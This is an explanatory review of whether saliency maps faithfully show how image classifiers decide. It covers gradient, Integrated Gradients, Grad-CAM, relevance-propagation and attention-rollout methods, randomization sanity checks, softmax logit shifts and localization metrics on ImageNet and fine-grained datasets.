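# Do sensible-looking saliency maps show how an image classifier really decides? Evidence from ImageNet and fine-grained datasets

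## What is a saliency map, and what would make it faithful?

A saliency map, also called an attribution map, is an image-shaped array of scores for one decision of an image classifier. Each score represents how much a pixel or region mattered to the model's output. Software usually displays the scores as a colour overlay, with red for high and blue for low. Researchers compute these maps for existing networks, without changing the networks. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) calls this the post-hoc approach, as opposed to building the explanation into the model.

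Suppose a network trained on photographs of birds labels a picture of a small blue bird on a branch "indigo bunting". The saliency map laid over the picture is red on the bird and blue everywhere else. A viewer will tend to conclude that the network recognised the bunting by its appearance, much as a birdwatcher would. That conclusion combines two claims. One is that the label depended on the pixels under the red patch, so that different pixels there would have led to a different or less confident answer. The other is that what the network took from those pixels is what people mean by an indigo bunting.

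*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), an early paper on saliency maps, ranked pixels by how strongly they affect a class score and stated: "One can expect that such pixels correspond to the object location". They often do, but the location alone reveals little about how the network decided. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives an example in which a standard network scored a photograph of two birds 100% for "bird" and 39% for "person". The map for "person" was red on the left-hand bird, parts of which the network had mistaken for a person.

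### How the scores come about

Most saliency methods take a trained network, an image and a target class, and return one score for each pixel or each cell of a coarser grid. The meaning of the score varies a good deal between methods.

The simplest map is the input gradient. Simonyan and colleagues take the logit $S_c$, the raw score that the network gives class $c$ before it turns scores into probabilities, and compute how fast it changes with each pixel:

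$$M_{ij}=\max_k\left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijk}}\right|$$

Here $I$ is the image, $i$ and $j$ give the pixel's position, and $k$ runs over its colour channels. A high score means that a tiny change to the pixel moves the logit a lot, in either direction.

A gradient describes the network only in the immediate neighbourhood of the image, and the output may be flat there. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-line case, $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2 the output climbs from 0 to 1, but it stops climbing at $x=1$. The gradient at $x=2$ is therefore zero, and the only input there is gets no credit. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline image $x'$, usually black, brightens it gradually into the real image $x$, and accumulates the gradients along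 the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the one-line case this yields $2\times\tfrac12=1$, the whole change. In general the scores add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline. The factor in front of the integral is zero for any pixel that matches the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel therefore scores zero even if the network relies on it, which is a problem for images of black objects such as crows.

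Grad-CAM works on a grid inside the network. Each filter in a convolutional network leaves behind a feature map $A^k$, a small array of numbers that record where in the image the filter responded. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient of the logit $y^c$ over the $Z$ cells of each feature map in the last convolutional layer. They use these averages as weights to add the feature maps together, and they drop negative totals:

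$$\alpha_k^c=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

For VGG-16, a standard network of the time, the resulting map has 14 by 14 cells, which software then stretches smoothly over the picture. On the usual input of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels. The soft blob that people find readable comes partly from the stretching, and a bird's eye can be lost because it fits inside a single cell.

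Layer-wise relevance propagation treats the output as a sum to share out. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, pass the output score backwards through the layers, and each neuron $k$ splits its share $R_k$ among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_{i\leftarrow k}=R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

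where $a_i$ is the activation of input $i$ and $w_{ik}$ the weight of its connection. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output. Bach and colleagues are frank about how little this conservation guarantees. One can satisfy it with a rule under which every pixel gets the same sign as the prediction, so that nothing in the image ever counts as evidence against the label. They conclude that such a decomposition is neither unique nor sure to mean anything.

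RISE, the method behind the picture of the two birds, needs no access to the inside of the network. Petsiuk and colleagues dim random parts of the image many times over and record the class probability $f$ each time. The score of a pixel $\lambda$ is the average probability over the random masks $M$ that leave it visible:

$$S(\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_M\big[f(I\odot M)\mid M(\lambda)=1\big]$$

The masks are drawn on a coarse grid and enlarged with soft edges, because masking pixels one by one can make the network's output change erratically.

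Attention rollout is for transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, and in each layer every patch takes in information from the others in proportions known as attention weights. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, worked with text, but the recipe carries over. They average the weights $W^{(l)}$ of a layer over its parallel attention heads, mix in the identity matrix $I$ to account for the signal that bypasses the attention step, and multiply the layers together:

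$$\hat A^{(l)}=\tfrac12\big(W^{(l)}+I\big),\qquad \text{rollout}=\hat A^{(L)}\cdots\hat A^{(1)}$$

The network reads the label off one extra token, and that token's row in the product supplies the patch scores. The formula does not include a class, so the map for a given image is the same whichever class one asks about, as Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) point out in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. "Indigo bunting" and the similar "blue grosbeak" would get identical maps. The original evidence was also uneven. Abnar and Zuidema compared final-layer rollout with input gradients and found a rank correlation of 0.54 for a model choosing between a singular and a plural verb, but only 0.13 for a model judging the sentiment of sentences. In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) apply rollout to tables of medical measurements.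 They treat it as a diagnostic of attention and do not call it a faithful attribution, because it leaves out most of what a transformer layer does besides attention.

Two maps of the same decision can disagree even when both are calculated correctly, because these formulas measure different things. The input gradient measures the effect of tiny changes to single pixels, while RISE measures the effect of dimming large random areas. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients as the whole image is gradually brightened from black. Grad-CAM measures the effect of changes to the last feature maps. Relevance propagation and rollout assign importance by rules that need not correspond to any particular change to the image.

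### Convincing and accurate

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties of explanations that people easily confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects "the true reasoning process of the model". Their paper is about language, but researchers now use the terms throughout interpretability. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), for example, takes both definitions from them.

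The red patch on the bunting makes the map plausible but doesn't show that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge faithfulness by looking, because anyone who could tell by inspection whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They also reject scoring explanations against human labels, because labels reflect what people think the model should use. Even usefulness is a poor guide to faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn when to trust the model, even though the highlights had no bearing on its decisions.

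The phrase "reasoning process" is a problem in Jacovi and Goldberg's definition. They themselves ask what a reasoning process is in a model and how anyone could compare two of them. A network performs a very long series of multiplications and additions, which a grid of coloured cells cannot reproduce. Selvaraju and colleagues had noted that a fully faithful explanation would arguably be the complete description of the model, which nobody can read. Sundararajan and colleagues instead require that two networks with the same output for every possible input receive the same attributions, even if they compute it differently. A map that meets this requirement can only describe how the output depends on the input, not how the network computes it.

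We can test that dependence with a specific claim about what changes the output, such as "covering the beak lowers the logit for indigo bunting more than covering an equal area of branch." An afternoon's work can refute that claim, whereas "the network relied on the beak" is too vague to refute. The deletion and insertion scores of Petsiuk and colleagues build on the same idea by hiding or revealing pixels in order of their rank on the map.

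A claim that a saliency map is faithful has to specify the kind of change made to the image, because a map can be right about small changes and wrong about removal. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with a baseline of zero for both inputs and actual values $x_1=1$ and $x_2=3$. Suppose $x_1$ is evidence from the beak and $x_2$ is evidence from the wing, so that the score equals the weaker of the two. Integrated Gradients gives the beak 1 and the wing 0. This is right for small changes, since dimming the wing slightly leaves the score at 1. But removing the wing altogether drops the score to 0, so the map, though calculated correctly, gives zero to a part that the score depends on.

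A recent definition writes the choice of change into faithfulness itself. According to Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, an attribution is faithful only relative to a model, a named family of interventions and a tolerance $\xi$. It has to meet two conditions. Under the condition they call agreement, the scores must predict what the interventions do: if $\Delta\ell$ is the observed change in the logit and $\hat\Delta\ell$ the change that the scores imply, then

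$$|\Delta\ell-\hat\Delta\ell|\le\xi$$

The other condition, validity, is that training has prepared the model for the altered inputs. The definition is hardly neutral, since it comes from Guide Labs, a developer that designed its own language model to satisfy it, but it does make clear what would count as failure. Its tolerance also fits Jacovi and Goldberg's emphasis that faithfulness comes in degrees and that strict faithfulness will probably never be found.

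Validity is hard to satisfy with images. Most classifiers were not trained on photographs with grey squares in them, so if the logit falls after someone greys out a bird's beak, the cause may be the unfamiliar square rather than the missing beak. Taken strictly, the condition would rule out many tests on off-the-shelf networks. The network of Simonyan and colleagues comes close to meeting it, at least for blanked-out patches, because they had zeroed out random parts of the training images for unrelated reasons. A test can drop validity and still require agreement, but that leaves some doubt about why the output changed.

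A saliency map for an image classifier is faithful to the extent that it accurately shows what the classifier's output depends on under specified changes.

### Two measurements from 2016

Selvaraju and colleagues were already measuring the two properties separately when they introduced Grad-CAM. To test the maps on people, they chose images containing exactly two kinds of object from PASCAL VOC 2007, an older collection of everyday photographs. They showed 43 online workers a map for one of the two and asked which object it depicted. Workers were right 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation, a finely detailed variant of the input gradient, and 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by the Grad-CAM map. Guessing would give 50%, so Guided Grad-CAM did modestly better than chance and guided backpropagation did no better. Deconvolution, an older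 gradient method, reached 53.33%, although the researchers thought its maps less attractive than those of guided backpropagation.

Fifty-four workers compared two networks that had given the same correct answer, using only the maps and a scale from −2 to +2. They favoured the more accurate network by 1.00 with guided backpropagation and by 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM.

To measure faithfulness without relying on opinion, *Grad-CAM* compares saliency maps with occlusion maps, which Zeiler and Fergus (2013) introduced in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. An occlusion map is made by covering a patch of the image, recording how far the class score moves, and repeating this across the picture. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation with occlusion was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, against 0.168 for guided backpropagation and 0.208 and 0.220 for two other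 methods. A short companion paper by Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016), also titled *Grad-CAM*, presents the human and occlusion results in one table.

They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than its rivals, which is fair as a ranking under this one kind of change. But a rank correlation of 0.26 is weak agreement, since 1 would mean that two maps put all patches in the same order and 0 that the orders are unrelated. The maps that did best with the workers were therefore a rather poor guide to which patches moved the score.

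### What the datasets allow

Much of the later evidence comes from four collections of labelled photographs. The class labels matter less here than the other things people have marked in the pictures.

| Dataset | Classes | Images | Marked in the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (challenge version) | 1,000, from goldfish to fireboats | about 1.2 million for training | boxes around objects, for the validation images and part of the training images |
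| CUB-200-2011 | 200 bird species | 11,788 | outline of the bird, box, 15 body-part points |
| Stanford Cars | 196 combinations of make, model and year | 16,185 | box around the car |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 37 breeds, 25 of dogs and 12 of cats | 7,349 | outline of the animal, box around the head |

The last three datasets are fine-grained, meaning the classes in each are all varieties of one kind of thing. ImageNet covers many kinds of things, though well over a hundred of its classes are dog breeds.

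The most obvious use of the annotations is to measure localization, the overlap between a saliency map and a region that people have drawn. Bounding boxes allow only a rough measurement, since a box around a perched bird also contains a lot of branch and sky. Outlines exclude this background, but ImageNet has them only for a small subset of images, which Chefer and colleagues used. Testing whether a map highlights the beak or the wing requires part annotations, and of the four datasets only CUB-200-2011 has detailed ones. It marks each part with a single point, so anyone scoring a map against the beak must first decide how far the beak extends around that point. The pet annotations allow a comparison of head and body. The car annotations mark only the whole car, so they don't show where the headlights are if a map suggests that a network uses them to tell two model years apart.

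All these markings show where people see something, not what a network uses, so a high overlap with them shows only that a saliency map is plausible. Testing whether the map is faithful requires changing the picture and checking the output, and the markings help with that too. A researcher can use an outline to cut a bunting from its branch and place it against open water, or use part points to cover the beak in one copy and the tail in another. Boxes are less precise. Blanking out a car's box also removes some of the background and leaves a rectangle of about the car's size and proportions, from which a network may still be able to guess the class.

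## Can a map look sensible whatever the model has learned?

Another test keeps the picture the same and changes the network. If a network that has learned to recognize birds and one that has learned nothing both produce a map with a red patch on the bunting, the patch is no evidence of what the first network learned. This is roughly what happens with some popular methods, though the reasons vary by method.

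### Scrambling the weights and the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea in two randomization tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the weight test, they replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers and compared its maps before and after. In the label test, they trained one network on the true labels and another on the same images with shuffled labels, then compared the two networks' maps.

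Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight test mainly on Inception v3, a convolutional network for ImageNet that had the right class among its top five guesses 93.9% of the time. They randomized its weights in 17 steps, starting with the layer that produces the logits and working towards the pixels, and made new maps as they went. They also randomized single layers while leaving the rest intact. For comparison, they used small networks, some convolutional and some not, trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small greyscale images of clothes).

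They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways. Two were rank correlations, one on the signed scores and one on their absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index, compares local patterns in the two maps, and the fourth compares the directions of their edges. To calibrate the measures, they compared gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with pure noise, and all four were within 0.002 of zero.

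The input gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the test, showing no change on any network or dataset, however much of the network was random. Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the paper's summary suggests. On ImageNet, its maps stayed about as close to the originals, by the structural similarity index, as those of the two methods that failed, perhaps because a smooth blob has little local structure to lose.

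In the Integrated Gradients maps for a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, the bird was still visible after several blocks of the network had become random. The correlation of absolute scores also stayed high, but the correlation of signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The large scores stayed on the bird, but whether a given pixel counted for or against the label became a matter of chance. Anyone who displays only the size of the scores, as many people do, would see nothing wrong. Multiplying the gradient by the image, a simpler related method, behaved the same way.

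The label test checks whether a map depends on the relationship between images and their labels, as well as on the network's weights. Adebayo and colleagues trained each network on shuffled labels until it got over 95% of them right, which it could only do by memorizing them. On new images it did no better than guessing. The input gradient changed substantially, and Grad-CAM's maps broke up into more disconnected patches. Guided backpropagation's maps also changed visibly, but they still marked most of the digit as positive evidence, and the digit remained clearly visible in Integrated Gradients. The test used only MNIST and Fashion MNIST, so it provides no direct evidence about ImageNet networks.

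Adebayo and colleagues made guided backpropagation maps for a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray, once with its trained weights and once with random ones. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable, so a radiologist who found the first reassuring would have found the second equally reassuring.

### Methods that redraw the picture

An edge detector is a simple image filter that marks sharp transitions in brightness. It involves no classifier and no training, yet Adebayo and colleagues found its output strikingly similar to the maps of the methods that failed. They explain the resemblance with a toy network that slides a single 3 by 3 filter $w$ over the image, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. Its gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

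$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+l}\,w_{kl}$$

where $\ell$ is the output and $a$ is 1 wherever the filter's response is positive and 0 elsewhere. Across a plain stretch of sky the filter responds in the same way everywhere, so the gradient is constant. Along the bunting's back the pattern of ones and zeros changes, and the gradient changes with it. The outline therefore shows up for practically any filter, including a random one. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only tentatively that something similar happens in deep networks.

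Methods that multiply by the image can also produce sensible-looking maps whatever the model has learned, for a more obvious reason. Black pixels score zero, as they do in Integrated Gradients with a black baseline. In MNIST the whole background is black, so only the digit can show up, whatever the network. When Adebayo and colleagues replaced the gradient with random numbers, the structure of the input still dominated the product. The same applies to the basic form of layer-wise relevance propagation in ReLU networks without bias terms, where it equals gradient times image.

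For guided backpropagation there is a theorem. On its way back through the network, the ordinary gradient stops at every neuron that was inactive for the image. Guided backpropagation also deletes every negative gradient value it meets. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, work out the effect of this deletion in a network with one convolutional layer and random weights. Let $y^{(j)}$ be the $j$-th patch of the image, $w^{(i)}$ the $i$-th filter and $V_{ij,k}$ the weight that connects that filter's response at that patch to the logit of class $k$. At each patch, guided backpropagation computes

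$$\sum_i \max(V_{ij,k},0)\;w^{(i)}\;\mathbb{1}\big[w^{(i)}\!\cdot y^{(j)}>0\big]$$

and then puts the results for all patches back in their places. The last factor keeps only the filters that respond positively to the patch. Random filters point in all directions, but those that survive this selection all lean towards the patch, so their average looks like the patch. The class enters only through the positive parts of $V$, and these have the same average for every class. With enough filters, the map for any class is therefore approximately the image itself. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters at most would bring the error below 0.1.

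If one keeps the negative values, positive and negative weights cancel and the same network yields random noise, as a network that has learned nothing should. Deleting the negative values therefore creates the attractive picture. Deconvolution, which also deletes negative gradients, gives noise in this simple network but starts to recover the image once the network includes max-pooling, a common step that keeps only the strongest response in each neighbourhood.

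The proof covers random weights, and Nie and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't carry over directly to trained ones, but they report the same pattern in a trained VGG-16 given an image of a tabby cat. When they computed maps for the top-scoring class and then for other classes picked at random, guided backpropagation gave almost the same map each time, while the input gradient changed greatly. This fits Selvaraju and colleagues' finding that people could not tell which of two objects a guided backpropagation map was for.

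Relevance propagation can also become insensitive to the class, but for a different reason. Many of its variants pass relevance back only through positive contributions, which makes the maps tidier. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) showed that this also makes the map lose information about where the relevance started. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 40% to the other. Class A starts with all its relevance on the left and class B with all of it on the right. One layer down, the left-right split is 60:40 for A and 40:60 for B. After two layers it is 52:48 for A and 48:52 for B, and after three it is 50.4:49.6 and 49.6:50.4.

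Real layers are larger and less regular, but the same mathematics applies. Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries, and a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which maps every starting vector to the same direction. The lower layers then determine the shape of the map, whatever the upper layers have learned about telling classes apart. Negative shares can prevent this. If each neuron passed 150% to the neuron below and −50% to the other, the difference between the classes would double at every layer. Sixt and colleagues tested a range of methods that modify backpropagation and found that nearly all were insensitive to the parameters of the upper layers. The exception was DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference image.

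### A shift that the probabilities do not show

The plain input gradient passes both randomization tests, but it has a weakness of its own, which Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, derive in a few lines. Write $f_i(x)$ for the logit of class $i$. The network converts logits into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_i=e^{f_i}/\sum_j e^{f_j}$. Now choose any function $g(x)$ of the image and add it to every logit:

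$$\tilde p_i=\frac{e^{f_i+g}}{\sum_j e^{f_j+g}}=\frac{e^{g}\,e^{f_i}}{e^{g}\sum_j e^{f_j}}=p_i,\qquad \nabla\tilde f_i=\nabla f_i+\nabla g$$

The common factor cancels, so the new network gives the same probabilities as the old one for every image and has the same training loss. But every logit gradient has shifted by the gradient of $g$, which can have any shape.

Suppose a network that distinguishes indigo buntings from blue grosbeaks takes two inputs. Let $x_1$ measure how slender the beak is and $x_2$ how sharply the bird's outline stands out, and let the logits be $f_{\text{bunting}}=x_1$ and $f_{\text{grosbeak}}=-x_1$. With $x_1=1$, the probability of "bunting" is 0.88. The gradient of the bunting logit is $(1,0)$, so the map correctly highlights only the beak. Adding $g=5x_2$ to both logits leaves the probability at 0.88 for any value of $x_2$, but it changes the gradients to $(1,5)$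 for the bunting and $(-1,5)$ for the grosbeak. A map of absolute gradient values then gives the outline five times the weight of the beak for both species.

The shift matters for experiments as well as for maps. If someone blurred the outline in this example and $x_2$ dropped from 1 to 0, the bunting logit would fall from 6 to 1, and the grosbeak logit would also fall by 5. The gap between them would stay the same, even though the drop in the bunting logit alone would look like a large loss of evidence. To tell whether covering the beak affects the choice of species, we need the rival logits as well as the logit for indigo bunting. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend that tests which remove pixels record probabilities or accuracy rather than logits.

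One remedy is to explain the difference between two logits. Its gradient is $(2,0)$ in both versions of the network, because $g$ drops out of the subtraction. Another is to take the gradient of the log probability,

$$\nabla\log p_i=\nabla f_i-\sum_j p_j\nabla f_j$$

which also removes $g$, since the probabilities add up to 1. In the example this comes to $(0.24,0)$. The price is that the gradient fades as the network grows certain: at $x_1=5$ it is below 0.0001, and on a real image a signal that small could easily disappear among numerical noise.

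Researchers have not settled on whether to compute maps from logits or probabilities. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that training a network twice could produce the same outputs and probability gradients but very different logit gradients. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that methods related to Grad-CAM tended to do better with probabilities and those related to Integrated Gradients with logits, while neither choice was consistently better for plain gradients. More generally, a network can be altered so that its maps change but its predictions do not, as *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates on an ImageNet network.

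This shows only that the training loss doesn't rule out a large $g$, not that ordinary networks contain one. But if the loss doesn't rule it out, it is odd that logit gradients so often follow the object. To explain this, Srinivas and Fleuret suggest reading a logit, up to a constant, as the logarithm of how likely the image is among images of that class. The gradient then points towards a more typical bunting, which differs from the photograph in many ways that don't distinguish buntings from grosbeaks. For example, it may have a crisper outline or a better-lit head, as a typical grosbeak would. On this account, the gradient is bird-shaped because the network has learned something about what birds look like, whether or not it uses that to name the species.

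Srinivas and Fleuret tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes. They added a training term that pushed the likelihoods implied by the logits closer to those of the real images, which made the gradients more structured and improved their scores as explanations. Pushing the likelihoods the other way made the gradients worse. The extra term also lowered accuracy from 78.01% to 72.20%. Since they manipulated the match directly, this is decent evidence that it affects how gradients look. They call it a conjecture that ordinary training produces such a match by accident.

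### Cleaning up the gradient

Raw gradients are noisy, and much work on saliency maps goes into making them look cleaner. SmoothGrad, an early and simple method, averages the maps from many noisy copies of an image. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) presents a more elaborate method for vision transformers, whose pixel-level maps often show a grid along the patch borders.

DAVE begins by throwing away part of the gradient. A transformer layer computes some weights from its input $X$ and then applies those weights to the same input. In an attention layer, for instance, these are the attention weights that mix the patches. A layer therefore has the form $F(X)=L(X)X+B$, where $L(X)$ stands for the weights and $B$ is a constant. Changing a pixel has two effects, since it alters both the material to be mixed and the recipe for mixing it:

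$$D_XF=\underbrace{L(X)}_{\text{kept}}+\underbrace{\big(D_XL(X)(\cdot)\big)X}_{\text{discarded}}$$

Wróbel and colleagues keep the part that treats the recipe as fixed. They say they do this because the other part can amplify small fluctuations in the input, and because they want to explain the transformation behind a particular prediction rather than the network's response to infinitesimal changes.

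The part of the slope that DAVE drops can be larger than the part it keeps. Transformers commonly use an activation function called GELU, $x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At $x=-2$, DAVE keeps $\Phi(-2)=0.023$ and drops −0.108. The true slope is their sum, −0.085, so a small increase in the input lowers the output even though the part DAVE keeps is positive. Judged by the effect of small changes, DAVE is wrong at this neuron. Wróbel and colleagues would fairly reply that they did not set out to describe small changes, but that leaves open which changes to the image a DAVE map does predict.

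Next comes the averaging. DAVE flips the image at random, rotates it by up to 20 degrees, shifts it by up to a tenth of its width and height, and adds noise. It computes the retained weights $W_L$ for 50 such copies, turns each result back to the original position, averages them and multiplies by the image:

$$\mathrm{DAVE}(X)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau,\epsilon}\Big[\tau^{-1}\,W_L\big(\tau(X+\epsilon)\big)\Big]\odot X$$

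Here $\tau$ is the random movement and $\epsilon$ the noise. A network usually gives much the same answer when a bird moves slightly, so Wróbel and colleagues argue that the explanation should move with the bird. The patch grid stays fixed while the image moves, so the patterns it creates average out once the movement is reversed in the results. They concede that these patterns contribute to the model's overall behaviour, but leave them out because they hardly vary between images and so help little in explaining a single prediction. A DAVE map therefore can't show whether a network depends on where the patch boundaries fall.

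The tests of DAVE used ImageNet and four transformers. One test used 500 two-by-two grids of photographs from four different classes and measured how much of the positive score for a class fell on the photograph of that class. An even spread would give 25%. DAVE scored 51% to 66%, beating the best competitor on every network by 1.4 to 11.9 percentage points. This test is more informative than measuring overlap with a single object, because if a map ignored the class, each photograph's share would stay the same whichever class was being explained. In the more usual comparison with bounding boxes, 79% to 83% of DAVE's positive score fell inside the box, the best result on three of the four networks.

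They also blacked out pixels from the least to the most important and tracked the class probability, which stayed higher with DAVE's ranking than with the others. So the classification depends little on the pixels that DAVE ranks low, at least when they are replaced with black. A map that covered the whole animal might also do well on this test, as long as the network depends little on the background. Wróbel and colleagues do not report a randomization test, which would be useful because DAVE's final step is the same multiplication by the image that kept the junco visible in a half-random network.

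### What passing a randomization test proves

Several researchers have since argued that the randomization tests need care. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task can decide a test's outcome. When every image is a white digit on a black background, almost all the variation between images lies on the digit. A network that has memorized random labels must still use the digit to predict them, so even a perfectly faithful map of that network would highlight the digit and resemble the map of a properly trained one. Using simple tasks they designed, Yona and Greenfeld showed that some of the original conclusions may reflect the tasks rather than the saliency methods.

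*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point about the weight test. When a network is randomized from the top down, the lower layers keep working until the randomization reaches them. Channels that respond strongly to the bird still send large values upwards, and these tend to dominate the output even when the weights above them are random. The partly randomized network therefore still depends on the bird, so a good map should still partly resemble the original, but the test counts this resemblance against it.

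They also show that uninformative maps can score very well. The calibration by Adebayo and colleagues already suggests this, since noise had a similarity of almost exactly zero to everything. A method that returned fresh noise for each request would get a perfect score on the weight test. Low similarity after randomization therefore can't be used to rank methods, because some of it may come from noise that was already in the maps.

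Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, propose two changes to the randomization test. The first averages each map over many noisy copies of the image before comparing maps, so that a method gains less from being noisy. The second, instead of comparing maps for similarity, randomizes the whole network at once and measures how much more complex, or disordered, the map becomes, on the reasoning that a network that has learned nothing should produce a more disordered map. This avoids using half-random networks and having to choose a similarity measure. But it assumes that a faithful map of a random network is disordered, and the toy network with one filter gives some reason to doubt that, because its true gradient traces the outlines in the image.

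These objections do little to weaken the case against guided backpropagation. Its maps changed little even when every layer was randomized, and the theorem of Nie and colleagues explains why without relying on any similarity measure. A clear failure is still informative, but a pass is now much less so because recent methods commonly pass. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) compares four methods on a video classifier that processes the patches of a clip as one long sequence. Layer-CAM is a relative of Grad-CAM, MambaLRP is a form of relevance propagation, and READ is the paper's own method. The table gives the results for one network on clips of people handling objects. Its last column shows the insertion score minus the deletion score, where higher is better.

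| Method | Correlation with the map after randomizing all weights | Correlation between maps for the top class and the runner-up | Insertion score minus deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-CAM | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.281 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.205 |
| MambaLRP | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.451 |
| READ | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.364 |

All four methods pass the weight test with correlations close to zero. Integrated Gradients has the lowest correlation and also the worst result in the last column, as expected if Binder and colleagues are right that noisier maps do better on the test. Passing shows that the model's weights affect the map, but not whether the map correctly shows how the model decides.

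Some of these methods do worse when maps for different classes are compared. Layer-CAM's maps for the two leading classes had a correlation of 0.70, which need not be a fault, because similar actions may share most of their evidence. Trędowicz and colleagues therefore also compared the map for the predicted class with the map for a class drawn at random. On the same network and dataset, MambaLRP's correlation fell to about −0.09, so its maps do depend on the class. Layer-CAM's stayed at 0.70, so its maps look much the same for an action unrelated to the clip, even though they change almost completely when the network's weights are made random.

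## What does it show when a map falls on the object?

Besides running randomization tests, researchers often check a saliency map's localization, meaning how much it overlaps with the bird, dog or car that people have marked in the picture. High overlap is weaker evidence that the network relies on the object when the map would often land there even if the network relied on something else.

### Measuring the overlap

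Let $S(p)$ be the score of pixel $p$, with negative scores set to zero, and let $M$ be the set of pixels inside the marked region. The pointing game looks only at the highest-scoring pixel and counts a hit if that pixel lies in the region. Over $N$ images the result is the hit rate:

$$\mathrm{PG}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max_p S_n(p)\in M_n\big]$$

Intersection over union (IoU) first turns the map into a region $R$ by keeping the pixels above some threshold. It then divides the area that $R$ and $M$ have in common by the area that they cover together:

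$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|R\cap M|}{|R\cup M|}$$

Mean IoU is the average of this figure and the same figure for the background. Pixel accuracy, a simpler measure, is the proportion of pixels that the thresholded map correctly labels as object or background.

The last common measure needs no threshold. It is the share of the total score that falls inside the region:

$$\mathrm{share}=\frac{\sum_{p\in M}S(p)}{\sum_{p}S(p)}$$

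Some papers call it relevance mass accuracy and others the energy pointing game.

A map can score well on one of these measures and badly on another. If a network tells terriers apart by their ears, a faithful map highlights only the ears. That map scores a hit in the pointing game and has a share of 100%, but its IoU with the outline of the whole dog is low because most of the dog is not highlighted. IoU therefore penalizes a map for leaving out parts of the object that the network ignores.

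### What a blind guess scores

Suppose a dog fills the middle of a photograph, taking up 70% of its width and 70% of its height, or 49% of its area. Without looking at the photograph or the network, someone draws a "map" that is just a red square in the centre, half as wide and half as high as the picture. The square lies entirely on the dog, so its pointing-game score and its share are both 100%. It covers 25% of the picture, so its IoU is 25/49, or 51%. If the dog moved a tenth of the picture's width to one side, all three scores would stay the same. Even a map that is equally red everywhere has a share of 49%.

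More generally, if the object fills a fraction $f$ of the picture, an even map places a share $f$ of its saliency on the object, and a randomly chosen pixel counts as a hit in the pointing game with probability $f$. An empty map, which marks nothing, has a pixel accuracy of $1-f$ and a mean IoU of $(1-f)/2$, because it labels every background pixel correctly and every object pixel incorrectly.

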